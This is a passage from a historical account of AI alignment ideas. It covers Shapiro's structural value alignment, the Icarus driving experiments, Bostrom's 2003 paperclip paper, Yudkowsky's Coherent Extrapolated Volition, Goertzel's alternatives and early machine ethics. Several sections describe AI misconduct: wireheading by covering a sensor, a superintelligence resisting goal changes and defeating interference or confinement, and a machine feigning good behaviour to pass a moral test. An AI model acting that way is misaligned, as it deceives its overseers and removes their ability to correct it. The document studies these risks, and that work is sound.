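Expected reward of a = Σ P(x | a) × R(x)

Expected utility of a = Σ P(x | a) × E[U | x, a]

Structural alignment means that the action makes no difference to utility once x is known, so E[U | x, a] equals E[U | x]. The designers have set R(x) to E[U | x]. The agent's expected reward and the user's expected utility are then equal for every action, so the agent and the user rank the actions in the same order.

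Shapiro and Gervasio called the result the "be all you can be" guarantee, because an aligned agent does everything it can to maximise the user's utility. The guarantee covers only what the agent tries to do, so an agent with poor sensors may still do it badly.

### A goldfish bowl on the back seat

Suppose a passenger values a trip at 100 if the car arrives on time, 80 if it arrives late and 0 if it crashes. The car can perceive its speed and the gap to the car in front. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that it never crashes with a long gap but crashes 30% of the time with a short one. The designers set the rewards from the passenger's utilities:

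| What the car perceives | What it means for the passenger | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long gap, target speed | on time | 100 |
| Long gap, below target speed | late | 80 |
| Short gap, target speed | 70% on time, 30% crash | 70 |

The car comes up behind a slower one. If it stays in its lane at the same speed, it will have a short gap, worth 70. If it slows down gently, it will have a long gap but arrive late, worth 80. If it changes lanes, it will keep its target speed, with a 90% chance of a long gap, worth 100, and a 10% chance of a short one, worth 70. The expected value of changing lanes is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, so the car changes lanes, as the passenger would want.

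Now the passenger puts a goldfish bowl on the back seat, where the car has no sensor. A lane change spills the bowl 60% of the time, and the passenger loses 50 points if it spills. The other two actions leave it upright.

| Action | Expected reward | Passenger's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane, same speed | 70 | 70 |
| Slow down gently | 80 | 80 |
| Change lanes | 97 | 97 − 0.6 × 50 = 67 |

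The car still changes lanes, which is now the worst of the three options for the passenger. Its reward function rewards a long gap at target speed, regardless of how the car got there. Structural alignment has failed because the car now affects the passenger's utility through the bowl as well as speed and distance. More driving experience would not help, since the car already predicts its reward correctly.

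The designers could fit a camera on the back seat. If they can't, they can use the car's own actions as a surrogate, because the car always has a record of whether it changed lanes. They then have to work out how many points a lane change loses on average. If one trip in twenty carries a bowl, the average loss is 0.05 × 0.6 × 50 = 1.5 points. A lane change is still worth 95.5 points, so the car keeps changing lanes and tips over most of the bowls it carries.

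This car is aligned by Shapiro's definition, because it chooses what the passenger would choose if he knew only what the car can perceive. But the passenger also knows about the bowl and would choose differently, so "the action preferred by the user" has to mean the action the user would prefer with only the agent's information.

### Four drivers in Icarus

Shapiro tested part of this approach with Icarus, a language for programming agents that learn. An Icarus program specifies which actions are allowed in each situation, and a separate reward function determines which of them the agent learns to prefer. Shapiro and the AI researcher Pat Langley used the term *separation hypothesis* for the idea that keeping allowed actions separate from preferences among them is an effective way to build intelligent agents.

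The test used a simulated freeway, a three-lane loop with several hundred cars, one of which could learn. On every cycle, the learning car went through the same list:

1. If a collision is imminent, slam on the brakes.
2. If there is a slower car ahead, choose between cruising, slowing down, moving left and moving right.
3. If the car is not at its target speed, speed up or slow down.
4. If a faster car is coming up behind, choose a response.
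5. Otherwise, cruise.

Reinforcement learning affected only the steps of the program that left the agent a choice. In an experiment reported in *Separating Skills from Preference* (2002), Shapiro and Langley kept the program fixed and changed only the reward function. Shapiro and Gervasio summarise the results for four drivers.

| Driver | Reward function | What it learned |
|---|---|---|
| Airport | penalises departures from target speed | follows closely |
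| Safe | penalises short times to impact, ahead and behind | keeps the longest following distance and departs furthest from its target speed |
| Goldfish | penalises speeding up, slowing down and changing lanes | follows most closely and cuts in front of faster cars least often |
| Reckless | rewards near misses and penalises departures from target speed | seeks out potential collisions |

The goldfish driver has an imaginary fishbowl as luggage. Unlike the car in the previous example, it had designers who knew about the bowl, and they used the driver's manoeuvres as surrogates for the state of the fish. It drove smoothly, as they wanted, but it also tailgated, because a driver that resists changing speed tends to creep up on the car in front and nothing in the reward function discouraged that. A passenger who cared about both the fish and his own safety would have needed a reward function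 that covered both.

The reckless driver could not ram other cars, because the braking rule came before any choice. Abbeel and Ng's program, which had no such rule, learned from a reckless demonstrator to hit cars about as often as he did. Shapiro and Gervasio thought their arrangement let designers use any reward function they liked. This is true only if the hand-written rules exclude everything unacceptable, and Weld and Etzioni's softbot had the same weakness.

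A second experiment compared this program with a "flat" one that allowed every feasible action in every situation. The flat program had over 20,000 combinations of state and action, compared with 24 in the structured one. Shapiro and his colleagues expected the structured agent to learn faster but earn less reward in the end, because it had fewer policies to choose from. It learned about a hundred times faster and was still earning more reward after 250,000 rounds. The flat agent could in principle have found a policy at least as good, but it had to search a far larger space.

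These experiments support the separation hypothesis, at least for a problem a person understands well enough to reduce to 24 combinations. They do not test value alignment, because the researchers wrote the four reward functions themselves instead of deriving them from any passenger's utilities. Their evidence for alignment was the proof in Shapiro's thesis.

### Is alignment always possible?

Shapiro and Gervasio stated that designers can always establish structural alignment, and so achieve functional alignment "between any user and any agent". They reasoned that x can be the full set of the agent's actions and observations. Structural alignment then holds automatically, because anyone who knows x already knows which action the agent took and can't learn anything more from it.

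The claim is correct but less useful than it seems, because it requires someone to judge everything the agent could do in every situation it could perceive. Shapiro and Gervasio acknowledged that this assessment "can become quite large" without good surrogate features, and said they were looking for ways to reduce the work involved. To illustrate roughly, the flat driving program has 20,000 combinations, so a passenger who spent one minute on each would need more than 330 hours. If the previous moment also mattered, there could be up to 400 million combinations.

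The questions are also hard to answer. To value "short gap, target speed", the passenger has to know how much he minds a crash and how likely a crash is with that gap. Chajewska and her colleagues had found that patients often gave inconsistent answers to questions about their values, like the first of these. Traffic statistics could estimate the likelihood of a crash better than he can. That likelihood also changes with the weather. The same gap is much more dangerous on ice, and unless the car can sense ice, its rewards will be wrong until somebody reassesses them.

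Good surrogate features would make the list much shorter, but the designers can choose them only if they already know how the agent could affect the user. For example, they would have to anticipate that a passenger might bring a goldfish bowl. The proof therefore shifts the difficulty from the agent's motives to the designers' knowledge of the user and the world.

The definition of structural alignment is still useful because it identifies a fault that designers can look for. It covers wireheading, for example. If the car could stick a photograph of an empty road over its forward camera, it would collect the reward for a long gap whatever was in front of it. The passenger would be much worse off than in other situations that look the same to the car, so the action affects him through something missing from the reward function. If the designers included the car's actions in x, they would have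 to ask the passenger to value covering the camera, and he would give it a very low value. This protects him only if somebody realises that the car could do it. Designers have a short list of actions to check when a car can only steer and change speed, but they have no such list for a machine that invents its own methods, like the ones Yudkowsky and Hibbard were discussing.

### Learning from a backseat driver

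Shapiro and Gervasio planned to reduce the burden by having the agent learn from corrections during use. Gervasio had worked on INCA, a program that helps people schedule the response to a hazardous material spill. INCA offers several schedules, the user picks one, and the program adjusts its estimate of what that user values. Similarly, a passenger in an Icarus limousine would call out "Slow down!" whenever he thought the car was going too fast. If slowing down was legal at that moment, the car would obey. It would also change its weights so that slowing down scored higher than cruising in similar conditions.

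They predicted that corrections would become rarer and then level off at a rate reflecting the best policy the car could express. Adding more features to the car's estimates would lower that final rate but slow the learning. On this account, if a passenger still objects to lane changes after months of use, the estimates are probably missing a feature.

This is easier on the passenger than answering thousands of questions, and it lets him correct the car in situations the designers had not imagined. But it gives up the guarantee that had made the method attractive, because the car starts driving before anyone knows that its values match the passenger's. The passenger also has to notice a bad choice in time to object. He can do that with a lane change, but not with a mistake that is fatal or that he cannot see. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was meant to ask before acting in such cases, but the limousine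 had no estimate of its own uncertainty to prompt it to do so.

### The principal-agent framing after 2018

Researchers concerned with advanced AI took up the word "alignment" from 2014, but this does not show that they got it from Shapiro. He continued to work on delegation. According to SERC's *Daniel Shapiro*, a later profile from a systems-engineering research centre, his research on delegation to value-driven agents directly informed his work at the centre.

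From about 2018, several safety researchers also returned to the economics of delegation. Economists use the term *complete contingent contract* for an agreement that sets the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Shapiro's proof in effect constructs such a contract, limited to what the agent can perceive. Real contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee everything or afford to write it all down, and much of the later work starts from that fact. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a Berkeley dissertation that Russell co-supervised, Hadfield-Menell argued that incomplete or incorrect incentives create a value alignment problem between a system and the people it acts for. Under Shapiro's approach, designers had to finish the contract before the agent began work. If they can't, the agent needs some way to act well in situations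 the contract doesn't cover.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* summed up its conclusion as "nope, doesn't pan out", since most existing results do not carry over to AI, but still thought the economic models worth extending. An agent that knows more than its principal can often extract more than the job would otherwise pay. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*. Such rents might allow AI agents to accumulate wealth and influence, and the models are the best available way to estimate the size of these rents.

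*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) works out when an agent's greater capabilities justify delegating to it even though its values are not fully aligned. The car that ignores goldfish bowls is a simple case. A nervous passenger who drives himself, and always slows down, gets 80 points on every trip. The car gives him 97 on ordinary trips and 67 on trips with a bowl on board. If one trip in twenty includes a bowl, the car averages 95.5, so he should let it drive. He should drive every trip himself only if more than about 57% of them include a bowl. If he can decide trip by trip, he should drive only when there is a bowl. The analysis assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, which neural networks often fail to do, according to the paper.

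Shapiro's passenger knows the car's reward function because people wrote it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) drops that assumption. In the paper, a designer delegates a risky decision, such as whom to treat, to an AI that may share the designer's objective or may be working against it. The designer can limit how many people in each group the AI treats and choose which information it sees. If the designer cannot put any bounds on how likely treatment is to succeed given that information, every gain in the best case brings an equal loss in the worst case. Shapiro's method does not help here because it assumes that the agent pursues the reward its designers gave it.

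Shapiro's method also has only one principal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. LaCroix uses "structural" to mean that alignment is a matter of governance, a sense unrelated to Shapiro's conditional independence. The reckless driver shows why "for whom" matters. A car with that driver's reward function could be perfectly aligned with a passenger who enjoys near misses, but people in the surrounding cars would have no say in the reward function and would have to rely on the braking rule.

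## Bostrom's 2003 paper and Coherent Extrapolated Volition, 2004

The reward function of Shapiro's car came from the utilities of its one passenger. A superintelligence would affect everyone, so its designers would have to decide whose wishes it should serve and what it should do when those wishes conflict. Nick Bostrom raised the question for academic readers in a six-page conference paper in 2003, and Yudkowsky proposed an answer in May 2004.

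### The first superintelligence and its goal

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it is good only at chess. He thought reaching human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days rather than years.

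The first superintelligence might therefore have no rival. It could develop weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, or ways to control people's moods and motives. It could also defeat any attempt to interfere with its goal. Like Vinge, Bostrom doubted that confinement would work, and he cited Yudkowsky's role-played trials as preliminary evidence.

The makers of such a machine set its goals. Wiener had thought complete intelligence incompatible with complete subservience, but Bostrom saw no reason why a machine should share the human dislike of being a slave. Its supergoal could be to serve humanity or to make as many paperclips as possible. In the second case, it would turn first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom imagined this as the result of a big mistake by well-meaning programmers.

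Bostrom also argued that a machine with a friendly goal would tend to keep it, because replacing the goal would make the machine less likely to achieve it. He called this elementary, but noted that it need not apply to people, who may have no single top goal. For that reason, he recommended giving a superintelligence an explicit top goal.

The argument applies equally to a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, and Bostrom said that such a machine would resist any attempt to alter its goal. In 2001, Yudkowsky had treated this resistance as the main obstacle to correcting a machine. Bostrom used the same reasoning mostly as reassurance, but it is reassuring only if the designers get the goal right. He also warned of a "false utopia", which looks desirable beforehand but irreversibly loses something people need to flourish.

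Bostrom did not think the designers had to spell out the goal in full. They could ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and more intelligence. He recommended giving it the goal of philanthropy towards all human beings and probably many other sentient creatures. If the benefits were vast, even a tiny share would guarantee someone a very long and very good life, so including everyone might matter more than exactly how the benefits were divided.

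Bostrom had analysed threats to human survival in *Existential Risks* (2002). In the 2003 paper, he compared the risk from superintelligence with another of those threats, the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He argued that a superintelligence could help people avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not make superintelligence safe. He concluded that the total risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

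This advice depends on how much safer a delay would make superintelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving nanotechnology unaided and a 70% chance of surviving superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the danger from nanotechnology, the overall chance of survival is 70%. If nanotechnology comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. But if designers use the extra time to raise the odds of surviving superintelligence from 70% to 90%, waiting gives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, which is slightly better. Bostrom's "great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict, and he did not estimate how much a delay would improve safety.

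### Who thought of the paperclips

Journalists usually credit the example to Bostrom, as Chen (2014) did in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* Yudkowsky has claimed it for himself, saying "As far as I know, it's me" on a podcast transcribed in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018).

The earliest dated use of the paperclip example is in a message Yudkowsky sent to Extropians, a futurist mailing list, on 11 March 2003. He mentioned an AI "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" and did not explain the example. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that began on 28 July, and put it online about a week later. But authors usually submit conference papers months ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. In 2023, Yudkowsky offered $200 for an earlier message of his own, and nobody seems to have produced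 one.

The editors of the community's wiki have changed their minds more than once about where the paperclip example came from. An old entry, LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, credits Bostrom. The revisions preserved in the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* replace "conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom" with Yudkowsky's mailing-list message. The two men knew each other's work, and Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky twice but credits no one for the paperclips. Either man may have borrowed the example from the other, they may have come up with it in conversation, or each may have invented it independently.

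They also disagree about the lesson. According to LessWrong's later entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky says he meant a machine whose makers gave it some other goal, but whose internal processes produced one that looks arbitrary to people. Safety researchers now call this an *inner alignment* failure. In Bostrom's example, the programmers specified the wrong goal, which is an *outer alignment* failure.

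Another SL4 member had suggested that a paperclip machine might think about what paperclips are for and branch out into report covers. In a message of February 2004, Yudkowsky asked why that would matter to "a mind that only wants paperclips". He was explaining why the machine would keep its goal and didn't say how the machine had acquired it, so the message doesn't settle what he originally meant.

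### What Fred would want

In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a goal stable while the machine rewrote itself, choosing something good for the machine to do, and framing any goal so that pursuing it would not wipe out humanity. He considered the third the hardest. CEV addresses only the second. "This says what I currently want," he warned. "It doesn't say how to do it."

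His first example is a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond, believes it is in box A, and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is A. His *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is B, because that is what he would choose if he knew the facts. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what that person would decide after certain changes:

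- *Knew more.* Fred learns where the diamond is.
- *Thought faster.* This also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought.
- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
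- *Had grown up farther together.* People change one another's minds, so the machine has to model them in company and not as if each had grown up in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky defined rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. He would readily agree with a wish at a short distance but find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

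The machine then looks for *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so this is not a majority vote. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

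### Three villagers and a well

Suppose a village's well is making people ill, and three villagers have money for one project. Ruth blames the pond and wants to fill it in. Omar wants a jetty on the pond because he likes fishing. Lena thinks strangers bring the illness and wants a wall to keep them out. She also resents strangers, and wishes she didn't.

| | Wants today | Extrapolated wish about the illness | Extrapolated wish about the pond |
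|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | fill in the pond | clean the well | muddled: would complain of the smell if it stayed and miss the birds if it went |
| Omar | build a jetty | clean the well | strong and clear: keep it |
| Lena | build a wall | clean the well | spread: equally likely to want a garden there or a place to swim |

Today no two of them agree. Once they know the facts, all three want to clean the well, so the machine can act on that wish. The wall drops out, because Lena's reason for it was false and she would rather be without her resentment. Omar's clear wish is probably enough to stop anyone filling in the pond, but not enough to get him a jetty that nobody else cares about. What happens to the pond in the long run stays open until the villagers have made up their minds. (Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing wishes, so these judgements are rough.)

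Most of the agreement comes from the villagers' shared wish to be well, since they disagreed only about what caused illness. If Lena knew strangers were harmless but disliked them anyway, and was content to, she would still want her wall. Extrapolation would then leave a real conflict, and the machine would have to weigh her wish against the others'.

If there was too much spread and muddle, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

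### Out of date in two days

Yudkowsky opened by promising that his text would not become "dreadfully obsolete until late June", when he planned to have an unexpected insight. He then added that it had taken two days.

Yudkowsky realized that he had confused two uses of CEV: as a pleasant world to live in, and as an *initial dynamic*, the first process the machine runs, which finds out what people would want to replace it with. They might choose another way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, or no AI at all. Rules that demand broad agreement make sense in a world to live in, but in an initial dynamic they could make the programmers' first attempt almost impossible to replace, because people would need broad agreement even to drop the requirement for it.

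He therefore demoted the rules about coherence and influence to features the later world might have, and said they should be in the initial dynamic only if they didn't slow its replacement. In the village, these rules protect Omar's pond. He left the old passages in to show that he was still working on the problem, and wrote that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

He also feared that people would enjoy arguing about what CEV would decide and neglect the technical work. Members of SL4 could point out problems for free, but to speculate about what CEV would decide, they had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass valid until the Singularity.

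### Why the programmers should not write the morality

Yudkowsky complained that other people's plans for machine morality all amounted to "Four Great Moral Principles", with no provision in case the principles were wrong. He had several objections to such lists.

One problem is that they leave things out. He supposed that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. A machine given only ten of them would ignore the rest, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. He thought programmers were unlikely to succeed in transferring even those ten, because persuasive moral statements work by appealing to feelings a machine would lack.

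A fixed list would also commit the future to the programmers' moral blind spots, even though morality changes. People alive in 2004 could remember segregated buses, and later generations may be as appalled by something now considered normal, such as caging chimpanzees. Under CEV, the machine would predict when people would be horrified and change course beforehand.

His last objection concerns fairness. He imagined members of al-Qaeda who are programming a superintelligence and are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew doing the same work. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to distrust his present opinions, extrapolate a wiser version of himself, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. They should then follow this advice themselves,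 and so should he.

This is a good argument for people who accept that they may be wrong about fundamentals. It won't persuade a group that is certain of its doctrine, and Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether even two cautious projects would find something to fight over. CEV also doesn't keep the programmers' morality out altogether. Yudkowsky wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," and the programmers still choose what counts as knowing more or being a better person.

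### The Last Judge

As a final safeguard, Yudkowsky considered a *Last Judge*, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted on it and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the machine off but not steer it, because steering would amount to taking over the world.

Yudkowsky was unsure whether a judge would help. An American of 1800 who saw the year 2000 might welcome the end of slavery but recoil from interracial marriage. Any future in which morality has improved will contain something that horrifies a judge from the present, so a veto could block a good outcome as well as a bad one. He left the question of whether CEV needed a judge to further theoretical work, and said that setting one up safely would be difficult.

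If the answer was no, he would let the programmers try another starting point, such as an idealised human with a push towards altruism. He allowed about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives the programmers log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and at that point they would be selecting the future they liked.

The judge also has to rely on the machine for the preview. If the machine has extrapolated badly, its prediction of how people will live may be wrong too, and the judge, who can only give a single yes or no, cannot question it.

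### Whose wishes, and which version of them

Yudkowsky proposed starting with the extrapolated wishes of the billions of people alive when the machine is turned on. Those wishes would determine whether to include chimpanzees in the next round of extrapolation, and what to do about infants and people with severe brain damage, whose minds may be too simple to want what others would call rescue. Bostrom had wanted other sentient creatures to share in the benefits, but under CEV they do so only if enough people would want them to.

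A human minority faces a similar danger. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20% of people care about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or exclude the 20% from the next round. He called this "a real possibility". Christian Rovner, a reader with libertarian views, objected that some rights should not depend on a vote. Yudkowsky replied that a machine can learn about such rights only from people, and that if he wrote down ten of them he would get at least three wrong.

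Yudkowsky argued against extrapolating each person's volition separately and giving everyone their own wish, because a collective process can later hand power to individuals, while an individual one could never rewrite the rules by which individuals interact. But a majority that wanted to dominate the rest would have no reason to hand over power, so starting with a collective process may be just as irreversible for the people who lose.

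In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a system called OpenCog, questioned whether extrapolation has a definite answer. He rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The machine finds that Susie reminds Fred of his mother and that a Fred who had outgrown this attraction would be disgusted by the marriage, so it concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel said he would be very wary of a machine that treated him this way. He added that an inconsistent person could develop into many different future selves, and that the answer would depend on how the machine averaged them.

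The CEV text contains partial replies. Yudkowsky agreed that people should not do this to each other, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. He thought different precautions suited a machine, because it could extrapolate more reliably and would not share the human urge to meddle. The many future Freds are an example of spread, so the machine should leave Fred's options open. But he conceded that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endpoints, each best by its own standard, and he would accept any of them that made a good place to live. To that extent, the programmers determine what humanity "wants" when they choose the definition.

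LessWrong's entry on *coherent blended volition*, a later proposal of Goertzel's, finds no strong basis for expecting people's wishes to cohere. Yudkowsky had argued that hatreds cancel out, because each side in Belfast or the Middle East wants the other to lose, while the goodwill of a Gandhi or a Martin Luther King extends to everyone and so adds up. He also expected much disagreement to disappear once mistakes of fact were corrected, as it did in the village. Yet people can disagree about liberty or the treatment of animals without hatred or factual error. He allowed for this, and said the project should fail rather than force an answer if humanity turned out to want nothing coherent. Researchers still disagree about convergence, and Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* examines whether widespread agreement on ethics could lead humanity to a mostly great future.

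Even a definite, coherent answer might be impossible to compute, because the machine would need a model of every mind and of how billions of people influence one another. Yudkowsky replied that it could get by with approximate results for the whole population, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal. He hoped this would be enough for "emergency first aid", measures so plainly necessary that most people would want them. He had less to say about the danger that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person, and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." Forbidding conscious simulations might bias the results or prevent extrapolation altogether.

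### Goertzel's alternative

In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, posted to SL4 in 2005, Goertzel had imagined people and AIs studying one extrapolator's output and revising their wishes, which another extrapolator would then extrapolate. He stressed that this was for amusement. His 2010 proposal, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), was more serious and dropped extrapolation. He used "volition" in its ordinary sense of what a person chooses, so if Fred chooses to kill Steve and marry Susie, that is his volition.

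CAV starts from what each person now wants and believes. Goertzel called this a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set", and kept the two together because a goal often makes sense only in the light of a belief. The machine searches for a single set that does well on four criteria:

- it is logically consistent;
- it is compact, meaning that a short description captures it;
- it is similar, on average, to the sets people actually hold;
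- the evidence supports its beliefs.

In the village, the evidence counts against Ruth's theory about the pond and Lena's theory about strangers, so the chosen set would probably include cleaning the well. But CAV would also take Lena's resentment into account, because she feels it now, even if she would rather not. Goertzel accepted that CAV would keep more of humanity's bad side than CEV. He thought this was more respectful, because people could outgrow their faults themselves instead of having a machine work out the result for them.

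Goertzel had some experimental support for staying close to people's present views. He had given a probabilistic reasoning program inconsistent sets of beliefs and let it repair them one belief at a time. The program sometimes ended up with beliefs very far from the original set, even though a consistent set was close to it. Goertzel admitted that this is not the same as CEV, but suggested that repeated small improvements to a person's views might similarly lead far from where they started.

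The four criteria leave a lot undecided, including how to weigh them against each other and how to take the average. Suppose one candidate set has similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to the views of three people, and another has 0.6 to all three. The first has the higher ordinary average, at 0.63 against 0.60. The second has the higher harmonic mean, at 0.60 against 0.25, because the harmonic mean penalises low scores. Whoever picks the formula therefore decides whether two people may override the third. Goertzel called these free parameters a feature, expected different groups to argue over them, and suspected that CEV would have just as many if anyone stated it precisely.

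His main argument for CAV was that researchers could try it immediately on simple programs with explicit goals and beliefs. Applying it to humanity would require scanning everyone's brain, which he thought possible within a few decades. Tim Tyler, commenting on the post, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived first.

Goertzel did not claim that CAV would provably produce a friendly machine, and in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, he and Pitt (2012) thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee one. That year he restated CAV as Coherent Blended Volition because, according to LessWrong's *coherent blended volition*, readers had mistaken aggregation for averaging. The new version blends people's values creatively and seeks the approval of everyone whose views are included. Approval would protect the third person in the example from the other two,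 but it would also let any one person hold up the result.

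## Machine ethics, 2000 to 2009

Yudkowsky and Goertzel asked what a machine should do if its actions would affect everyone. In the same years, a group of philosophers and computer scientists, most of them at universities, asked how to get acceptable behavior from much simpler machines, such as driverless trains and programs that remind patients to take their medicine. Their field became known as machine ethics, which is about what machines themselves do, unlike computer ethics, which is about what people do with computers.

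In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) based the case for the new field on a problem engineers already had. Designers could not work out the right response to every situation in advance, because hundreds of engineers contribute to a complex machine and often nobody can predict how its parts will behave together in new conditions. The paper's example was an out-of-control driverless train that can steer towards either five railway workers or a child, a kind of choice that the driverless trains then in service took no account of. Allen, Wallach and Smit concluded that such machines would need some way to assess the ethics of their own options.

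### A moral Turing test

Colin Allen, a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, had begun working on machine ethics some years earlier with Jason Zinser and Gary Varner, an ethicist colleague. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), they asked whether a computer could follow ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's, and how anyone could tell whether it was behaving morally.

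Turing had proposed testing a machine's intelligence by having a judge converse with it and with a person without knowing which was which. A moral version restricted to conversation about ethics would reward a machine for talking well, so Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested a comparative test. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant behaviour, one of a person and one of a machine in the same situation, and says which of the two behaved less morally. The machine passes unless judges pick it significantly more often than the person. The test doesn't require a definition of morality or an explanation from the machine.

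Allen, Varner and Zinser pointed out that people often behave badly, so a machine could pass the test and still fall well short of what its users would want. Counting pairs also hides rare disasters, because a machine that behaves slightly better than a person in 95 of 100 cases and lets someone die in the other five would pass easily.

The test also can't show whether a machine that behaves well has good motives. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would behave impeccably until it passed, if it knew that passing would make people trust it more. This matters little when testing trains and hospital software, which can't plan that way, but Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried about machines that could.

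### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Allen and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, brought the early work together in their book *Moral Machines* (2008). *Moral Machines and the Threat of Ethical Nihilism* notes that the book returns to the moral Turing test. Allen and Wallach sorted designs by where the machine's moral standards come from. In a *top-down* design, programmers turn an ethical theory or a set of rules into an algorithm. In a *bottom-up* design, the machine acquires its standards through learning or simulated evolution. A hybrid uses both.

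Jeremy, a program named after Jeremy Bentham, is about as simple as a top-down design can be. As Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, it applies Bentham's principle that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. The user lists the possible actions and the people each would affect. For each person, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure, which Jeremy scores from 2 to −2, and its likelihood, scored as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies the two scores and adds up the results for each action.

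Suppose a surgeon could kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. If Jeremy's user rates every death as very displeasurable, every rescue as very pleasurable and all these outcomes as very likely, killing the one scores 5 × 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 6.4. Doing nothing lets the five patients die and scores −5 × 2 × 0.8 = −8, so Jeremy recommends the killing. Its arithmetic is correct, and a person strictly following the same theory would have to agree. Most ethicists reject the theory because of cases like this.

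Rules, the other obvious basis for a top-down approach, had the problems that Asimov used as plots. Wallach and Allen added that even a single rule can conflict with itself. A machine told never to harm people has no permitted option if everything it could do, including doing nothing, would harm someone. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat this point in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

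Bottom-up designs avoid having to choose a moral theory. The philosopher Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and of letting someone die, labelled acceptable or unacceptable according to motive and consequences. It then gave plausible answers to many cases it had not seen. But the network couldn't give reasons for its answers, and Guarini concluded that an agent also needs principles, because without them it has trouble revising what it first learned. The computer scientists Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that machines learn from the whole web by counting the approving and disapproving words that appear near descriptions of an action. They thought it might be safer for machines to imitate millions of people than a few ethicists, though a machine trained this way would presumably be only about as ethical as the average web page.

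### The patient who refuses an antibiotic

After Jeremy, the Andersons and Armen built a hybrid system, taking the duties from ethical theory and having a program learn from cases how to balance them. Michael Anderson and Armen were computer scientists, and Susan Leigh Anderson was a philosopher who specialised in applied ethics.

The group based its work on the theory of W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who in 1930 listed seven *prima facie* duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm. A person should fulfil each duty unless a stronger one overrides it. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case, and the group thought this would let people rationalise almost anything. The group wanted a program to extract a rule from cases on which ethicists agreed. They could then test the rule on further cases and revise it where it failed, which is how the philosopher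 John Rawls thought people should develop moral principles.

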